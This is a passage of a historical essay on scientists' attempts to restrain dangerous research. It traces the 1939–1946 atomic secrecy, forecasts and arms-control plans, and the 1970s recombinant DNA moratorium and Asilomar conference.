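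His friends cabled Paris with a workable scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to help, as did the editor of the *Physical Review* and a rival group in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined, although he doubted that the secret would hold or that fission could produce a devastating explosion.

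Joliot-Curie refused for several reasons, according to Weart. He believed in the international fellowship of science. He doubted everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, and if others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought, like Fermi and Bohr, that a bomb was many years away. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official history, adds that the earlier publication of one letter seems to have decided the matter. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. As far as they knew, it came from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics department.

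On 22 April the French team published a count of 3.5 neutrons per fission. This was one too high, but the correct figure also allowed a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed at once. Meanwhile, the physicists at Columbia had decided to publish everything.

### Graphite and plutonium

Szilard kept asking individual scientists to withhold results, and in 1940 two of them withheld important ones. The first result concerned graphite. Slow neutrons split uranium nuclei more readily than fast ones, so a reactor needs a material, called a moderator, that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Fermi's measurements showed that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists also measured graphite, probably with contaminated samples, and wrongly rejected it. They turned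 to heavy water, a rare form of water that came mainly from one plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

The other result came from Louis Turner, an American physicist who worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself split. He sent Szilard his draft paper and asked whether he should publish it. Szilard saw, as Turner had not, that chemists could separate plutonium from uranium. Uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, is extremely laborious to extract because it is chemically identical to the common form. Turner agreed to delay publication.

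It is hard to say how much these silences achieved. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, but he also notes that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed them. German physicists worked out the plutonium route themselves about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard. Censorship also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed that prominent physicists' names had vanished from American journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

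Grace examined the question in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of AI. As MIRI's *New report* summarises it, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning they were a good bet given what he knew. But they may have made little difference in the end, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Ord's figures suggest that emigration was one of these reasons, since half of the German nuclear physicists whom other scientists were citing before 1933 had left. Ord's overall judgement is similar to Grace's, that the atomic scientists had considerable foresight and some notable successes but did not obviously do good overall.

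The campaign's most lasting result was secrecy. Wellerstein told Grace that voluntary silence turned into screening by journals, then civilian government secrecy, and by 1943 military secrecy. The physicists who started the secrecy thought it would be temporary.

### From tons to pounds

In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published the first estimate of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He put it at 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected escaping neutrons back in. No aeroplane could have carried such a bomb. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated the critical mass at "a pound or two".

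The gap came mainly from different assumptions, not arithmetic. According to Weart, physicists in 1939 pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium, which they correctly judged impractical as a weapon. Nobody had seriously considered extracting a substantial quantity of uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of the natural metal. Frisch and Peierls asked what would happen if somebody did, and if fast neutrons rather than slow ones carried the reaction. With slow neutrons, the heat would have pushed the uranium apart before much of it had split. American researchers overlooked this problem for two years, until the British told them about it.

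Frisch and Peierls wrote up their idea in a secret memorandum, and the British government set up an expert group, the MAUD committee, to examine it. Using Ord's figures, the table compares the committee's report of July 1941 with what happened. The table also includes a forecast that Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, made in late 1942 when he asked for money to build the bomb. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT.

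| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in one bomb | 10 kg (MAUD) | About 51 kg |
| Explosive yield | 3.6 kilotons (MAUD) | About 13 kilotons |
| Cost of the uranium plants | $20 million (MAUD) | At least $870 million |
| Running cost per uranium bomb | $1.4 million (MAUD) | About $97 million |
| Cost of the whole project | $400 million (Bush) | About $2 billion |
| First bombs | End of 1944 or early 1945 (Bush) | July 1945 |

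The physics predictions were good enough to plan with. The Hiroshima bomb used about five times as much uranium-235 as MAUD had predicted, but it would have worked with less than half of what it contained, and its yield per kilogram was close to the forecast. The cost estimates were wrong by factors of 40 to 70, because nobody had built factories like these before. Such errors may have helped the project. Ord suggests that if the Americans had foreseen how hard it would be to detonate plutonium, they might have abandoned a route that produced more bombs at about a third of the cost.

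Many of the scientists cared most about another forecast, that Germany might get the bomb first. Frisch later explained that he had carried on because the idea was reasonably obvious and some German scientists had very probably had it too. That was a sound guess in 1940, but the Allies did not seriously investigate the German programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. Germany had given up trying to build a bomb in 1942. In 1943, before any such investigation, some of the project's leading physicists worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, and began theoretical work on doing the same to Germany.

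Ord still thinks it was reasonable to race, since nobody could be sure the Germans would fail and the stakes were enormous. Einstein, who had helped alert the American government, regretted it. He said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing."

### How the scientists lost control of the project

In August 1939, Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. Roosevelt responded to the letter, which popular histories often treat as the start of the American bomb project, by setting up a committee under a veteran official named Lyman Briggs. The committee approved only $6,000 for research and took months to pay it out. An army officer on the committee told Szilard that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good. When the MAUD report arrived in 1941, Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark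 Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

Bush then took the British findings to Roosevelt and won approval for a huge expansion in a single meeting. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) contrasts Szilard with Bush. Szilard thought that expertise should carry authority, as it did among physicists. Bush knew how Washington worked, had friends throughout the research establishment, and left policy to politicians and generals. He had also been slow to act. He disregarded an unofficial copy of the MAUD report until the official one arrived, and when a National Academy of Sciences panel favoured more work on fission, he commissioned another report to review the panel's. But he was sifting through many proposals whose proponents all called them vital to the war, and he had no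 easy way to tell that the fission work really was.

The expansion changed the scientists' position. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the project as in the first three. At its peak the army's programme, known as the Manhattan Project, employed about 125,000 people, and scientific work took only 8 per cent of the budget. Roosevelt reserved decisions about the weapon for himself and a handful of senior officials, and Bush told the physicists not to discuss policy.

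### Plans to prevent an arms race

Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark, ignored this division of labour. He thought that a secret American and British bomb would start an arms race with the Soviet Union, and that the two governments should act to prevent one before anybody used the bomb. He wanted them to tell Stalin that the project existed and to open talks on joint control of atomic energy. In his memorandum to Roosevelt of July 1944, excerpted in *The atomic bomb* (2017), he argued that governments could judge one another's sincerity only by asking what concessions each would make. On this view, an early offer would be useful even if Stalin refused, because the two governments would learn something about his sincerity.

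Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Churchill was hostile from the start and later wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed with him, but the following month he and Churchill signed a secret agreement at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, to keep the project hidden, continue it after the war and put Bohr under surveillance. When Einstein heard of the failure, he suggested informing leading scientists in the main countries directly. According to CERN Courier, Bohr thought that they should respect wartime security.

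Churchill was trying to keep a secret that had already leaked. A Soviet agent in London had passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, and by 1944 Moscow was receiving thousands of pages from inside the project. With hindsight, Ord concludes, Britain and the United States would have lost little by following Bohr's plan, though nobody can say whether Stalin would have responded well. Neither Churchill nor Roosevelt knew how much the spies had taken, so they thought the plan would give away far more than it would have.

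In the spring of 1945 Szilard prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt, who died on 12 April before he could see it. Szilard's contacts then got him an appointment at the White House, but Truman, the new president, sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard argued against bombing Japan, warned of an arms race and proposed that scientists advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes wrote afterwards that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression. By Szilard's account, Byrnes also said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Had Roosevelt lived, he might well have listened to Szilard and done nothing, since he had signed the Hyde Park agreement seven months before his death.

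Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried a more formal approach. The laboratory's director allowed James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, to lead a study of the bomb's social and political implications. The Franck Report, completed in June 1945, predicted that America could not keep its monopoly for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an agreement on control much harder to reach. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. Its opening passage, reprinted in an exhibition text from the art gallery GRIMM, says that the scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on policy, but that the political dangers were too great to leave out.

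The government did consider a demonstration and put the question to a panel of four physicists, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer. They reviewed many options and reluctantly decided that none would make Japan surrender. In July Szilard and 69 others at the project signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first been told the full terms of surrender and given a chance to accept them. They also asked him to weigh the danger of an arms race. The petition probably never reached him. The Allies' final warning to Japan, issued later that month, did not mention a new kind of weapon.

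The atomic scientists disagreed about using the bomb, and some had changed their minds, so officials had no single, settled position to follow. Teller wrote in early July 1945 that using the bomb might make peace more likely by convincing people how terrible it was. Szilard himself had made a similar argument in January 1944, in a letter to Bush quoted in The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians*. He wanted governments to seize all the world's uranium, by force if necessary, and doubted that they would act "unless high efficiency atomic bombs have actually been used in this war".

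### The Baruch Plan

The idea of international control eventually reached the highest levels of government. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces it through a series of official plans. The most inventive was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, named after the two officials who chaired the committee behind it. Consultants working under Oppenheimer drafted most of it.

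The consultants thought that inspectors alone could never stop a determined government from cheating. They proposed that a United Nations agency should own all the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a weapon, while countries kept their own power stations. Any government that opened a uranium mine would then be committing a violation, and nobody would have to work out what the uranium was for. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no single state would gain much if the system collapsed. The plan made one technical mistake in assuming that the agency could supply power stations with uranium "denatured" so that nobody could make bombs from it.

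Truman's administration chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American proposal at the United Nations in June 1946. He kept the agency but returned most mining and refining to private companies, and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. His proposal would have kept the veto and left each state to punish its own offenders.

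Neither government would make the first concession. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal military secrets when the United States still had its bombs and could withdraw, while Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anybody could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own. In December 1946 the commission in charge of the talks voted ten to none for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

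Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. US–Soviet relations had been worsening since early 1945, and in early 1946 the exposure of a Soviet spy ring and a dispute over Soviet troops in Iran damaged them further. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so it is hard to rule out that a better offer could have secured a deal. The arms race then went much as Bohr had feared. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the two countries' combined stockpile grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The world total fell after the Cold War but is now rising again, according to Glaser's *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (2025).

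### Checking whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group to study whether a fission explosion could set off a much larger one by fusing light nuclei. Teller noticed that either bomb would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth. He asked whether this heat might also fuse nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea, in which case a single test could burn the whole planet.

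Physicists had raised similar ideas before. In 1903 Rutherford joked about a wave of disintegration passing through all matter, and in 1922 Francis Aston called the detonation of the oceans too improbable to take seriously. By 1942, however, scientists were planning a bomb that would put the idea to the test. Some of the group dismissed Teller's concern, but Oppenheimer took it to Compton, his superior, who recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

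The group went back to the calculation at once. A fire of this kind can spread only if the fusing nuclei release energy faster than the hot gas loses it to its surroundings. Teller had first found that the fire could spread because he had made very cautious assumptions, each of which made a runaway reaction look more likely. After redoing the calculation with more realistic assumptions, he and the others agreed that such a reaction was impossible.

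This was an act of humility, since the physicists were prepared to let a calculation stop a wartime project. Ord objects that secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the work, so a question about the survival of humanity got less external scrutiny than an ordinary journal article. He also objects that the reviewers wanted the bomb to go ahead. That matters because the danger disappeared when they replaced cautious assumptions with realistic ones, a step at which it is easy to be too generous. Ord suggests the project could have told one team to make the strongest possible case against going ahead and asked another to redo the analysis independently. German physicists faced a similar question about fission. According to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction was certain to stay under control.

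Twelve years later, the Castle Bravo test of 1954 in the Pacific showed how wrong such calculations could be. The bomb's main fuel was lithium, which comes in two forms. The designers at Los Alamos, the main American weapons laboratory, assumed that lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion and lithium-7 would do nothing. They removed much of the lithium-7 and predicted a yield of five megatons, about 350 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. But fast neutrons broke up the remaining lithium-7 too, producing more fusion fuel, and it contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The yield was three times the prediction. Fallout spread over a much larger area than planned and sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

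Ord argues that before taking even a small chance of ending the world, people should want the probability of a major error in the calculation to be below 1 per cent. He notes that the same community later made a major error on a related problem, predicting the yield of the Bravo test, after more years of work and with better knowledge of fusion. The two calculations were not quite alike, since the 1942 group only had to show that a reaction would die out, which can leave room for mistakes. But that room protects less reliably against overlooking a reaction, as the Bravo designers did, than against getting a number wrong.

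### Whether position or interests decided the outcome

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied the atomic scientists' efforts. In a passage quoted by Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*, they argue that prestige, expertise, good reasoning and access to leaders are not enough, and that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Langosco accepts a weaker version, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with.

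The early history of the project supports them. Szilard and Bush both told Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Szilard's warning led to a slow committee, while Bush's led to the Manhattan Project. But Bush had stronger evidence, because by 1941 British scientists had produced a design. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without Einstein's letter.

Frisch and Peierls are harder to fit into the theory. They were refugees with no official standing, yet their short memorandum started the British programme. They told a government at war how to make a decisive weapon, so it had good reason to listen. A commenter on Langosco's post similarly argues that scientists with no more influence than Bohr have changed policy in other fields when their conclusions suited the government's interests.

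Bush's later career is the best evidence against the strong version. He feared an arms race as much as Bohr did. In September 1944 he and his deputy, James Conant, warned the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years, and they recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. A year later Bush wrote to Truman that a secret race "can lead to a very unhappy world". In December 1945 Byrnes, whom Szilard had irritated, adopted a version of Bush's plan for control. Bush had the access and political skill that Szilard lacked, but he failed on this question too, because he could get the US government to consider giving up the bomb but could not make the Soviets trust the offer.

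Scientists' access to decision-makers therefore explains why some of them went unheard better than it explains the arms race. Governments took the physicists' advice when it offered a way to get a weapon and resisted it when it meant giving one up. Access was not decisive in the use of the bomb against Japan either, because the four physicists who had that access could not find an alternative they believed in.

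The scientists had more influence after the war, once they organised. Szilard and others founded associations and a journal, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and campaigned successfully to put American atomic energy under civilian rather than military control. The political scientist John Mark Hansen thinks the norms they promoted are part of the reason nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation and the memory of Hiroshima could explain that equally well, and according to Palladium, Szilard thought it was mostly luck.

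## Recombinant DNA from 1973: a pause called by the researchers themselves

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. The technique dates from the early 1970s, and by 1974 leading biologists who used it were asking colleagues around the world to stop some of the most promising experiments. Physicists in 1939 could not agree even to delay publishing their results, but the biologists stopped the experiments, wrote safety rules for themselves, and loosened the rules when the dangers did not appear.

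To move a gene from one organism to another, a biologist needs something to cut the DNA, a carrier (or "vector") to take the piece into a cell, and a host cell to copy it. Restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to cut up invading DNA, do the cutting. In 1972 a laboratory in San Francisco isolated one called EcoRI. Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis at Stanford found that its cuts leave "sticky ends", which join readily to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A common carrier is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium.

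The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s. Biologists generally believed that after decades in the laboratory it could no longer live anywhere else, but they had not tested this thoroughly.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to study how genes work in mammals. He planned to use SV40, a monkey virus that inserts its DNA into the chromosomes of the cells it infects. Berg reasoned that any gene attached to the virus would go in with it. Mertz, his graduate student, intended to try the reverse and put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, which would copy them in bulk.

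In June 1971 Mertz described this plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, near New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and made human cells in a dish look cancerous. He feared that if *E. coli* carrying SV40 DNA escaped and settled in people's guts, people might catch cancer from one another. Pollack telephoned Berg, who was 14 years older and far better known. In Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Mertz recalls Berg asking who this "kook" was.

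But Berg then asked virologists, friends and lawyers what they thought. He found no hard data showing a danger, but he could not convince himself that the experiment was safe. He later said he would have taken the risk if he alone had been exposed, but he doubted he had the right to take it for the people around him. By the end of 1971 he had called off the step that would have put the virus into bacteria. His laboratory still joined SV40 to bacterial DNA in a test tube and published the result.

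Some evidence about SV40 was already reassuring. The virus had contaminated some batches of early polio vaccine, which manufacturers had grown in monkey kidney cells. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists together to review the risks of tumour viruses, and they found no sign that the several million people who had received such vaccine had unusual rates of cancer. But this evidence covered only the virus itself, and Pollack was worried about a gut bacterium that might keep making the virus's DNA indefinitely.

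Scientists in the same competitive field reacted to such risks very differently. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a dispute over hybrid viruses found by Andrew Lewis, a young government virologist. Lewis would share them only with laboratories that acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which employed Lewis and was the main US funder of medical research, eventually required recipients to sign an agreement, and a number of them broke it.

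### From a conference letter to a moratorium

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated the enzyme EcoRI, told a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to join two plasmids. Someone remarked that scientists could now combine any DNA. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards, and they set aside half an hour on the last morning, after many people had left.

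Those who remained voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Singer and Söll then wrote to everyone who had attended, and only a slim majority wanted to publish the letter. It appeared in *Science* that September. In this early warning, the people who stood to gain most from the technique said that hybrid plasmids or viruses "of unpredictable nature" might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

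The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee, which met for one day in April 1974. Norton Zinder, a member, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July they did so in a public letter with 11 signatories, including Watson, Boyer and Cohen. The Berg letter asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. Committee members disagreed about putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, so they only asked colleagues to weigh such work carefully. They also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

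Nobody could enforce the moratorium, yet Berg wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that it was "universally observed", despite widespread consternation. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent out hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop work he had already begun. A supplier of restriction enzymes told customers in an enclosed notice not to use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments.

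Szilard had asked for less in 1939 and failed. One difference is that he was a refugee on the margins of his department, while the signatories of the Berg letter were among the most eminent people in molecular biology. Their pause was also much easier to agree to than his request. The biologists had no war to prepare for and did not have to keep secrets, the pause was due for review within months, and most of them depended on a few public funders.

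### The meeting at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) puts attendance at 153, including 133 molecular biologists, four lawyers and 16 journalists. The journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the audience that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

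They nearly did not agree. A working group on plasmids proposed six classes of experiment with detailed restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, demanded that its members raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little experience of this. Watson now wanted to end the moratorium without the group's restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), Watson also heckled that they could not even measure the risks. He was right, but he saw this as a reason to get on with the work, while others saw it as a reason to be careful.

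Two proposals made a compromise possible. The first was to grade experiments by estimated risk and set precautions for each grade, which avoided a choice between banning them all and allowing them all. The second, from Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, was to breed bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside a laboratory. This is called biological containment, as distinct from the physical containment provided by cabinets, filters and air locks. Several participants stayed up that night and by morning had designed a safer virus vector on paper.

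On the third evening the lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold scientists liable for injuries and said the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. Another lawyer, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned that if the scientists did not take the lead, less knowledgeable and less sympathetic people would step in. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and by noon the next day almost everyone had voted for it. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg were among the four or five who voted against. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its final wording.

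### How the rules matched containment to hazard

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the final scheme. The design of every experiment had to include containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. There were four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
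|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards can be assessed and should be minimal, as when the bacteria already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more harmful or an infection harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Could well produce something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filters, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened hosts and vectors |
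| High | Could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

Mertz's original experiment shows how this worked. The first question was where the DNA came from. SV40 is an animal virus, and its DNA was going into a bacterium, so the work needed a moderate-risk laboratory. It also needed a host and vector shown to have little ability to grow outside the laboratory. Such strains were still under development in February 1975, so the experiment had to wait.

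Suppose the researcher then purified a piece of SV40 DNA and showed that it lacked the part that turns cells cancerous. She could put that piece into an ordinary vector straight away, still in a moderate-risk laboratory. Once safer hosts and vectors became available, she could move the work to a low-risk laboratory. Each new piece of knowledge or equipment made the research easier, so scientists who disliked the restrictions had good reason to produce both.

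The statement deferred experiments that were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. Researchers were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

Berg and his co-authors called these gradings provisional and expected to revise them up or down. They admitted that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outdoors and that molecular biologists did not usually study this, so they asked for specialists to do the research. The committee on leaded petrol had made a similar request in 1926, without result. This time the request went to an agency that had money for research and was about to write the rules.

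### The 1976 guidelines and the evidence that loosened them

The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In the summer of 1975 the committee drafted permanent guidelines that many people thought weaker than the Asilomar agreement. Forty-eight biologists signed a protest, and Berg also objected. The committee tightened the draft in December, and the NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

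The NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone. It could require grant recipients to follow its rules, which covered most university researchers but not private companies. It also promoted the research it oversaw. Donald Fredrickson, who became its director in July 1975, thought the public had to have a say and set up a second advisory committee that included ethicists, students, a judge and a consumer advocate. He later estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half his time from 1976 to 1978.

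In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, the city appointed a board made up mostly of ordinary citizens to review recombinant DNA research. After long hearings, the city passed an ordinance in 1977 that added containment requirements and health monitoring. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed, partly because members disagreed with one another and partly because scientists lobbied against the bills.

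Meanwhile, specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 to examine the feared hazards concluded that *E. coli* K-12 would not turn into a dangerous gut microbe. Peterson reports that participants in further workshops in 1977 and 1978 reviewed the experiments to date and generally rejected the prospect of "super pathogens". The most direct test of Pollack's fear used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. NIH virologists put its DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Biologists also learned that genes move between species in nature, so the laboratory combinations were less unnatural than they had seemed.

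The NIH made its first substantial cuts to the rules at the end of 1978, nearly four years after Asilomar. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on its committee, blames part of the delay on the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he explains that proposals to change them could therefore look like attempts to break them. Lederberg had worried at Asilomar that the recommendations would be turned into legislation. They never became national law, but they did become difficult to change, and by early 1979 even Singer was complaining that the NIH was relaxing them too slowly.

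The remaining restrictions were lifted quickly in the early 1980s. By about 1982, local institutions were handling most of the oversight that remained. Walters thinks the whole episode set research back by two or three years at most.

### Whether the caution was justified

Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. In his view, the people who had thought there was no risk were right. That makes the moratorium a false positive. Containment might have prevented accidents in the early experiments, but it can't explain the whole record, because most of the experiments took place after the rules had been loosened.

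Fredrickson argues that a fair judgment of whether the pause was a mistake has to ignore everything scientists learned after 1975. Walters makes the same case in more detail. Nobody in 1973 could estimate the harm, but the dangers of working with infectious microbes and tumour viruses were well known. Anderson's criticism is harder to answer, because he and a colleague brought evidence to Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid working group had also made relevant calculations, but the debate moved too fast for most people to absorb them. So some of the ignorance at Asilomar was avoidable, and a meeting with more specialists in infectious disease might have reached milder rules sooner.

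The rules also slowed the research that could show whether they were needed. Fredrickson complained that they "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to find out the real risks. Precautions taken before the risks are known often create this problem, and the Asilomar scheme only partly solved it. The scheme let researchers do risky experiments in laboratories with stronger containment, but few of these existed and they were expensive to build.

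Some benefits, however, did not depend on whether the feared hazards were real. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that Berg and the geneticist George Church consider better physical safety in laboratories one of the meeting's most important results. Many molecular biologists had trained as chemists and had never learned to handle germs. Berg also thought that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, though the hearings in Cambridge suggest that this trust had limits.

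For defenders of Asilomar, humility meant admitting ignorance, choosing precautions that could be undone and looking for the missing facts. This approach slowed research for a few years, but it could have prevented an epidemic if Pollack had been right.

### What the organisers left off the agenda

Critics think the scientists were much less humble about their own right to decide than about microbes. The organisers confined the meeting to laboratory safety and explicitly excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, calls the meeting "an inherently political event". She argues that it was designed to support a decision to let the NIH run voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude the most basic questions about military, industrial and medical uses. This is the failure of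 framing that Jasanoff describes, in which experts define the problem before anyone else is involved.

The guest list supports the criticism. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the activist group Science for the People. He could not come and suggested a younger member, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists. The group argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a voice. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the final statement, regretted the absence of ecologists with a global point of view.

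Berg replied that gene therapy, genetic screening and modified crops were still far off in 1975, and that the immediate question was whether planned experiments would make people ill. He expected society to deal with the other issues as they became imminent. This is a reasonable defence of a three-and-a-half-day agenda, but a weaker one for weapons, which were already imminent. Cobb writes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Most people apparently assumed that the recent Biological Weapons Convention had settled the issue.

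A discussion of weapons would probably have achieved little, though. The Soviet government was already prepared to break a treaty, so it would hardly have obeyed a resolution by biologists. According to Grace, Baltimore still thought decades later that natural organisms made more promising weapons than engineered ones. The omission illustrates the limits of voluntary restraint more than a missed chance to stop the programme. Such restraint binds only people who care about their colleagues' opinions or their grants.

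Money was also missing from the agenda. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on a key gene-splicing technique. Cobb thinks that if the application had come out in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

### Conscience and the fear of regulation

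Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's legacy as scientific self-regulation rather than any specific rule. The participants certainly wanted to protect self-regulation, among other things. Cobb thinks they accepted reform because they feared harsher federal rules, and Fredrickson describes them closing ranks after the lawyers had spoken.

Fear of outside control is a good explanation for the lopsided vote on the last morning, but a poor one for the three and a half years before it, when a few people acted against their own interests and their colleagues went along. Berg gave up his experiment in 1971, when no government was threatening to regulate it and hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it. The New Hampshire letter and the moratorium also came before the lawyers' warnings, and by publicising the danger they made regulation more likely.

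The researchers' later behaviour was more mixed. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported proposals to abolish the NIH committee they had helped create and to make the remaining rules voluntary. They were probably motivated partly by the same willingness to follow the evidence that had made them cautious in 1974, and partly by impatience with paperwork.

### Participants' doubts about a second Asilomar

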